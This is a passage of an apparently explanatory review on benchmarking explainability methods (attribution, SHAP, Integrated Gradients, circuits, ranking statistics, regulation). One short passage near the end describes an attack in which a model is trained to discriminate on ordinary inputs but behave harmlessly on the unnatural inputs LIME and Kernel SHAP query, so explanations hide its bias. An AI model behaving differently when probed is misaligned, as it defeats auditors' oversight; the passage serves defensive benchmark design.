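| How fast does the output change when the feature changes slightly? | 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | equal |
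| How far does the output fall when the feature becomes 0? | 21 − 9 = 12 | 21 − 12 = 9 | x₁ |
| How far does the output fall when the feature becomes average? | 21 − 15 = 6 | 21 − 13 = 8 | x₂ |

The plain gradient answers the first question. Occlusion answers the second when it replaces features with zero, and the third when it replaces them with their averages. All six numbers are exact and the features don't interact, but a benchmark that sets features to zero would mark the third answer as wrong, and one that sets them to their averages would mark the second as wrong.

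Interactions between features add another choice. For x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, so occlusion gives each feature 1, whereas Integrated Gradients with the reference (0, 0) gives each ½. Occlusion measures how much the output falls when one feature is removed, while Integrated Gradients divides the total change in output between the features.

With correlated features, the user must also decide whether the value filled in for a missing feature should be plausible given the others. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of filling it in agree only if the features are independent. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods start from different assumptions. A conflict is evidence of an error only if the methods share the same reference, path and way of altering the input.

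### Why no simple explanation fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight methods into one framework. Each method replaces the model f near the input with a simple linear model g, chosen to minimize

average of loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of x

The methods differ in the neighbourhood and the loss. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features off in different combinations. SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature and matches the slopes of f and g, and it becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, and it becomes gradient×input as that number approaches 1. The framework therefore predicts the two pairs of similar methods that Krishna and colleagues found.

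It also leads to what Han and colleagues call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood.

The curve x² between 0 and 1 shows why. The best straight line, x − ⅛, is never off by more than ⅛, so d = ⅛. The tangent at x = 1 is the line 2x − 1, which fits almost perfectly near 1 but is off by 1 at x = 0. Any other line is also off by at least ⅛ somewhere, and testing it on a neighbourhood that includes that point will show the error.

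The theorem rules out a simple explanation that is accurate everywhere, unless the model is simple too. For a linear model d is 0, so one explanation can fit every neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't rule out a best explanation for one neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues stress that choosing the neighbourhood determines the best explanation. One method could still be the best in every neighbourhood that people care about, since the proof needs only one neighbourhood where the method does badly, and that neighbourhood may be contrived. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT because they don't fit the framework.

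Han and colleagues tested explanations of a network that predicts life expectancy by altering the features that each method ranked lowest and checking how little the prediction changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient×input did best when they set those features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead. The network and the explanations were the same, so the results differed only because the test did. Differences between tests probably also explain some of the disagreement between quality metrics.

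### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't guarantee

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that satisfy completeness (introduced earlier with Integrated Gradients) and linearity. If a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a linear method scores each feature using only that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

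With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′). Take x = 1, the reference x′ = 0 and two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both f and g equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so both attributions are 1. But the slope at x = 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to many features, because anyone can build such a pair for one feature and add functions of the others.

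The theorem extends this to any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the output will rise or fall. The rule's worst-case success rates on models whose output rises and on models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily meet this condition.

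The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class. It doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or SHAP is miscalculated, or that either fails on a typical trained network. The plain gradient isn't complete, so it falls outside the theorem, and it does show which way the output moves when the input changes by a small enough amount. Users can also run the model on altered inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the task is concrete.

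Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients has both.

### Explanations that are correct but uninformative

An explanation can also be exactly right without telling its reader anything new about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who knows the model's general class and its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but not informative by this definition.

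The gradient has the same problem if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. The function

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x)

never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope swings between −4 and 6. Its gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting its behaviour a short distance away. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if there is a known limit on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit.

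These results cover tabular data and conclusions that hold for every model in the class. A real network may be much smoother than its class requires, so a gradient could be a good guide even though nobody has proved it. But a standard faithfulness score only measures whether an explanation matches the model, so it can't detect the problem. A benchmark would need a separate test of what people can predict from the explanation.

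### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The comparisons so far have varied the method and kept the model the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) instead applied one method, SHAP, to different models that predicted the same labels. Across 24 datasets, 35.4% of the 93,510 pairs of explanations had a correlation below 0.5. Explanations of tree-based models agreed much better with each other than with those of linear models.

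SHAP may still have described each model correctly, because two models can both predict "high risk" for different reasons. The result is a problem for people who treat an explanation of one model as a fact about the data.

Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a related limit for correlated features. A credit model may rely mainly on income after one training run and mainly on the ratio of debt to income after the next. No single ranking of the features can then match every retrained model, stay the same across runs and order every pair at once. Averaging over many runs gives a stable ranking, but it leaves features that can stand in for each other tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the feature rankings in 68%.

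The proof allows for a correct explanation of one particular trained model. But it does mean that a benchmark has to specify whether it evaluates explanations of that model or of what models usually learn from the data. Reporting ties might lower a method's score in the first case and raise it in the second.

### Should researchers agree on the purpose first?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field built its methods before deciding what they were for. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. These shares are approximate. The team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, which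 is compatible with an error rate from about 4% to 30%.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. When choosing a method, 53% had considered ease of use or good documentation, and 29% had considered the method's research backing. Although 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 76% had found explanations at least moderately helpful. People who found explanations useless may have been less likely to answer the survey.

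Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss the objection that agreement could emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where successful methods came before the theory. They reply that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear sign of progress, and that explainability has none. Benchmarks could supply one, but the three-answers example suggests that without a definite question, a benchmark's scores would rise as readily from arbitrary changes in the test as from real improvements.

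### The case for one standard per question

These results don't make every answer equally good. In the three-answers example, "How far does the output fall when x₁ becomes 0?" has one correct answer, 12, which anyone can check by running the model. Even *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which criticizes methods applied to already trained models, accepts that they can in principle succeed. It objects that they come with no guarantee, because standard training doesn't prepare a model for them. MIB, the circuit benchmark, already gives separate scores for two questions, how well a circuit does a task and how closely it matches the full model. Some answers are also wrong whatever the question. For example, Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave credit to inputs the model ignored.

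This is a good argument for benchmarking each question separately instead of seeking one overall winner. Hesse and colleagues' patch-removal score comes close to this design, and its rankings barely changed with the seed or the reference image.

But a fixed question doesn't guarantee that the ranking of methods carries over to another model. Compare the model f from the three-answers example with a linear model at the same point, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3:

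| Model | Output | Fall when x₁ or x₂ becomes 0 | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₁ + x₂² | 21 | 12 and 9 | 12 and 18 |
| 6x₁ + 3x₂ | 21 | 12 and 9 | 12 and 9 |

The question and the correct answers are the same for both models, but gradient×input is perfect on the linear model and reverses the order on the other. Occlusion is right on both because it computes the answer directly. A method that computes the exact answer to a benchmark's question can therefore win on every model. The ranking of faster methods that only approximate the answer still depends on how well each one does so on a given model. FunnyBirds fits this pattern, as it measured the importance of the same bird parts on three networks and found only moderate agreement between the rankings.

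The faster substitutes matter because computing a direct answer can be slow, as it was with occlusion. A benchmark with a fixed question can measure how much accuracy the substitutes lose, and on which networks.

Circuits are a harder case because even a fixed question can have several perfect answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The team also searched the network for two different XOR algorithms, and each passed every intervention test in more than one place.

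It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, where nobody can check every candidate. Méloux and colleagues discuss either adding stricter criteria until only one explanation remains or accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the model. Under the second approach, a benchmark would have to test a circuit's predictions on new inputs and interventions, because differing from a published circuit would not be enough to make it wrong.

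## What would a standard benchmark of explanation quality require?

Benchmarks disagree less when they fix one question at a time, but their rankings can still mislead in other ways. The table lists each requirement for a standard and a failure it would prevent. Many of these failures occurred in the studies described so far.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the question and the intervention that answers it | A test that sets features to zero marks correct answers about average values as wrong |
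| Fix the reference input, the explained output and the software | Two libraries return nearly unrelated explanations under the name "Integrated Gradients" |
| Include random and trivial baselines | A score looks respectable although a random map would beat it |
| Publish reseed noise | A gap between two scores passes for progress although a new seed could reverse it |
| Report each metric separately | A stable but empty explanation gets a decent average |
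| Vary architecture, size, training and domain independently | Nobody can tell which of the four caused a method to fail |
| Set a rule for methods that can't run | A method looks good because it was only tested where it works |
| Hide part of the test | Teams tune their methods to the public examples |

MIB, the circuit benchmark, probably comes closest to a standard benchmark. It uses a fixed intervention, includes random circuits, reports its two scores separately, and has a private test set. But its results table has no error bars, and nearly half the cells are empty.

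### Questions and settings

A benchmark's question has to name the operation that answers it. "Which pixels matter?" leaves the choice open, while "How far does the label's score fall when this patch turns grey?" has one answer per patch. Readers also need to know how each explanation came about. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods, in three blocks:

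- The question: the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature and how the software processes the map for display, and the reference input.
- The method: how it fills in absent features, its path or sampling scheme, which mathematical properties it satisfies (such as completeness), and its number of steps or samples, with seeds.
- The evidence: a sanity check, at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and any known weaknesses that apply.

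The usual sanity check replaces the network's weights with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

In one of their examples, a team explains ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients. The entry lists the predicted label's raw score as the output, a heavily blurred copy of the photograph as the reference, and 200 integration steps, which give an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The entry fits in a paragraph, so completing the checklist takes authors very little work.

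It lacks an item for the name and version of the software, which matters because Captum and Zennit disagreed even with the same reference and number of steps. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) ask for the version and settings of the software that computes a metric. They explained one handwritten digit with three methods and scored the explanations with four implementations of Infidelity, each at its default settings.

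| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

The score for the same Integrated Gradients explanation varies by a factor of more than 20,000 across the four implementations, which Le and colleagues attribute to different default perturbations. All four rank the three methods in the same order, but a test of three methods on one digit is too small to show that implementations usually agree on the ranking.

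Good reporting makes a result reproducible, but two fully documented papers can still be impossible to compare because they use different settings. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, also warn that researchers can adjust a metric's parameters, deliberately or not, until their preferred method looks best. In Aksoy's test on skin lesions, a higher threshold was enough to put LIME in first place. A benchmark that fixes its settings before anyone sees results prevents such adjustments.

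Fixed settings can be unfair too, since Grad-CAM might have done better on EfficientViT at a layer nobody tried. One remedy is to tune every method with the same small budget, on data kept separate from the scoring data.

### Baselines, noise and separate metrics

A random explanation gives a metric its zero point. If a method scores s and a random map scores r, the formula

adjusted score = (s − r) / (1 − r)

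puts random maps at 0 and a perfect score at 1. On the Pointing Game, r was 0.61 in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. Grad-CAM's 0.93 on ViT-B/16 becomes 0.82, and its 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 becomes −0.15.

Trivial baselines expose other faults in metrics. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect robustness score, and Chen's rule for counting marked tokens beat language-model judges without using the description. When a baseline like this beats real methods, the metric needs fixing before anyone uses it to rank methods.

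The benchmark should repeat the metric's random removals, the method's own sampling and the training of the network, and publish the spread of scores for each. Readers can then calculate the smallest reliable difference between scores, as in Chanin's audit of sparse autoencoder scores. Repeating only the metric doesn't show whether a ranking would stay the same if the network were retrained.

A benchmark should report its metrics separately. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout had the best Max-Sensitivity of all the methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested, at 0.090, but its Pointing Game score was 0.64, barely above random. They describe its maps as nearly flat. Averaging the two results would make rollout look like a reasonable compromise.

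### Crossed designs and empty cells

Most comparisons of networks change several things at once. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, changed architecture, size and training together. A crossed design tests every architecture at every size, with every training recipe and in every domain. Here is part of such a design, with invented Grad-CAM scores.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
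| Ordinary attention | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Linear attention | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Linear attention lowers the score by 0.30 at both sizes, and size hardly affects it. If only the large network with ordinary attention and the small one with linear attention were tested, the difference of 0.32 could be due to either attention type or size. Testing every combination of the four factors, with two options for each, requires at least 2⁴ = 16 networks, or 48 with three training seeds each.

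Some cells will stay empty, because a small language model can't do every task and some methods don't work on every architecture. The Friedman test needs a score for each method on each network, so Nishankar and colleagues left attention rollout and AttnLRP out of it. This is fair to the other methods, but the ranking then doesn't show a serious weakness of these two, which is that they can't be scored on every network. It would be better to publish each method's coverage next to its rank, with the reason for every gap, because a method that isn't defined for a network has a different problem from one that takes too long or lacks software.

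A standard benchmark also needs a rule for scoring failed explanations. Suppose 78 of a method's 100 maps are unusable, as with Grad-CAM++ on MaxViT. If the other 22 score 0.90 and the benchmark gives each failure the score of a random map, 0.61, the method scores 0.67 overall.

### How many networks does a ranking need?

After a significant Friedman test, Nishankar and colleagues used the Nemenyi test, which compares all pairs of methods by their average ranks. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least a critical difference (CD) apart. *MARS* (2026) gives the formula for k methods, with N standing here for the number of networks:

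CD = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

The multiplier q grows with the number of methods, because more pairs create more opportunities for a chance result. For 11 methods at the 5% level, it is 3.219, the value used in *A Novel Online Stacked Ensemble for Multi-Label Stream Classification* (2018). With eight networks,

CD = 3.219 × √(11 × 12 / 48) = 5.34

This is more than half the distance between first and last place. On the Pointing Game, only three of the 55 pairs of methods are that far apart, as calculated from the published scores. In those pairs, SmoothGrad beats saliency and gradient×input, and Grad-CAM beats gradient×input. Nishankar and colleagues therefore describe smaller differences without claiming that they are significant.

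Solving the formula for N gives the number of networks needed to separate 11 methods.

| Gap in average rank | Networks needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 2 | 57 |
| 1 | 228 |

Even 57 networks would be too few to reliably detect a true gap of exactly two ranks, because the measured gap would fall short of two about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 90 networks.

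*MARS* describes the Nemenyi test as conservative, because the test applies one strict threshold to every pair of methods. If researchers name a single pair in advance, the multiplier drops to 1.96, and they need only 22 networks to detect a gap of two ranks.

Switching to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another common test, wouldn't solve the problem for a benchmark with eight networks. Even if one method beats another on all eight, the p-value can't be lower than 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. A standard correction for 55 pairs of methods requires a p-value of about 0.0009 or lower, which is possible only with at least 12 networks.

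Adding photographs doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the ranking on each network more precise but still leaves only eight networks. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it looks. At 11 seconds per explanation, occlusion would need about a week on one graphics processor to explain 1,000 photographs on each of 57 networks, though robustness tests would multiply that time.

It is harder to find 57 networks that count as separate evidence. The calculation treats them as independent samples, which means that, apart from the methods' overall differences, the ranking on one network shouldn't help predict the ranking on another. Networks from the same family break this assumption. Suppose the 57 came from 19 families with three sizes each, and the gap between two methods correlated at 0.5 within a family. They would then hold as much information as

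57 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5) = 28.5

independent networks.

A benchmark also has to state which population of networks its average represents, such as the ones people use most or one of each design, because that choice affects which method ranks first. Nishankar and colleagues chose backbones that span different designs. SmoothGrad has the best average rank on the Pointing Game, 2.94 compared with 4.06 for Grad-CAM. Without the two EfficientViTs, Grad-CAM ranks better, at 1.92 compared with 3.25 for SmoothGrad.

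### Ways of combining the results

*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) describes two further weaknesses of average ranks. The ranks treat small and large differences alike, and adding or removing one method can change the conclusion about how two others compare. Both weaknesses affect the comparison of Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, calculated here from the Pointing Game scores on all eight backbones.

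| Way of combining | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank among 11 methods (lower is better) | 4.06 | 2.94 |
| Average rank with only these two methods | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| Backbones on which it beats the other | 5 | 3 |
| Average score | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Worst score | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Grad-CAM beats SmoothGrad on more backbones than it loses on, but SmoothGrad has the better average rank. This is because Grad-CAM falls behind most of the other methods on the EfficientViTs, and each method that ranks between the two there adds to Grad-CAM's average rank. If the other nine methods were removed, Grad-CAM would rank ahead of SmoothGrad, although neither method's scores would change.

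Meta-Rank's combined score builds on pairwise wins, which don't depend on which other methods are included. But pairwise wins can form a cycle. If three networks rank three methods as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B on two networks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A win also counts the same regardless of its margin, so Grad-CAM's 0.98 against 0.97 on ResNet-50 counts as much as its 1.00 against 0.70 on MaxViT.

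Publishing the full table without a total avoids these problems, but people choosing a method will then combine the scores in their own way. LATEC instead reports the spread of each method's ranks alongside the average. For someone who can't test methods on their own network, the worst score is probably the most useful addition, because a heatmap doesn't show when the method has failed.

### Tuning to the test

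Once a benchmark becomes a standard, researchers will optimize for it, as Matryoshka attribution already does by training on MIB's circuit task.

People can also tune models to do well on a benchmark. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both query the model with unnatural inputs. The attacker trains a model to discriminate on ordinary inputs but not on the unnatural ones, so the explanations look harmless. A benchmark that alters its inputs in a recognizable way is vulnerable to the same attack.

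To test whether rankings transfer to new networks, a benchmark would have to keep whole networks private, including at least one with a design that doesn't appear in the public part. MIB keeps its test prompts private, but every team knows the four language models it uses. The private prompts can reveal that a method has overfitted to the public prompts, but not that it works only on those four models.

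### Judging explanations by what they predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into a masculine Spanish phrase. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active for all of them could represent either "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "male". Distinguishing these readings requires a sentence unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor.

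A benchmark should therefore include cases where rival explanations predict different behaviour. The researchers judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, attention maps fail all three, and probing classifiers pass on reproducibility but get only a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that people have named, fail on prediction. The researchers based these judgements on their reading of the literature, not on a new experiment.

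*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) turns prediction into a competition. The competition builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for models that solve olympiad problems. Each test item consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a way of changing the problem. Entrants predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. In one geometry problem, for example, software can change the side lengths of a triangle and calculate the new answer.

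The design scores each prediction against the model's answers to the changed problems, so it doesn't require agreement on which explanations are correct. The hidden test uses 30 unpublished problems, available to entries only on the organizers' offline servers. With at least eight models, this gives about 240 items. The organizers also ban extra labelled data for the types of change in the test.

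On a model with eight billion parameters, a simple baseline that uses a probing classifier to read the model's internal signals reached 58% accuracy. Another simple baseline, a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons, reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%.

The test's 240 items share 30 problems, with eight models for each, so they may not be independent. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points if the items were independent, but 16 points if a method were always right or always wrong on all eight models for a given problem. The organizers plan to estimate uncertainty by resampling items, but resampling whole problems would be safer.

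Repeated submissions are a further risk because the leaderboard shows results on the hidden set in real time. Even with independent items, the best of 20 random guessers would score about 56%. The organizers therefore limit the number of submissions.

The rules of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge allow entrants to use any signal from the model, including the probabilities of its output tokens. The winning method could therefore detect failures very well without explaining anything, as the stronger baseline already suggests. The public validation data also include every type of model in the hidden test, so a win wouldn't show that a method works on an unfamiliar architecture. The challenge website lists a submission deadline of October 25, 2026 and a workshop date of December 11.

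### Do good scores mean useful explanations?

Most of these requirements concern whether an explanation matches the model, which is separate from whether it helps people. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that faithful explanations needn't seem plausible to people, and regard experiments with people as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help.

Asking people for their opinion is a poor version of that experiment. According to the same review, people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation. Their ratings also vary with the task and their cultural background. When a heatmap looks strange, they can't reliably tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault. User studies therefore can't replace faithfulness scores, because people might accept a convincing explanation that gives the wrong reasons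 for a prediction.

A more informative study would measure people's decisions. One group would see only the network's predictions, while each of the other groups would also see explanations from one method. Researchers would count how often each group catches the network's mistakes, then correlate each method's improvement over the predictions-only group with its automatic scores. The study would need many methods, because even with ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant.

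Current benchmarks are far from meeting these requirements. Nishankar and colleagues used only automatic metrics, which they acknowledge are stand-ins for human interpretability. Le and colleagues reviewed 17 software packages and found none with a metric for whether an explanation meets its user's needs, which they think user studies are better suited to assess.

### What standards and law ask for

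Official documents are much less specific than these proposals. In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO, 2025). Its stated scope is to describe approaches that can meet the aims of different groups, including academics, industry, policymakers and end users. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the specification gives guidance on when those approaches apply during a system's life cycle. Neither ISO's summary nor BSI's mentions a metric or a minimum score. Dembinsky and colleagues list the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the bodies that call explainability a crucial part of trustworthy AI, but that aim is too general for a benchmark to measure.

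The EU's AI Act goes further by creating legal duties. Seth and Sankarapu summarize Article 13 as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable. They argue that companies will struggle to show compliance without standardized metrics, and call for separate benchmarks in fields such as healthcare and finance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

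The delay leaves time to develop metrics, but a legal minimum score would be premature. If a regulator had required a score of at least 0.6 on the Pointing Game, a random point would have passed in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. If it had required an Infidelity below 10, the same explanation of a digit would have passed with the metric's original code and failed with Quantus.
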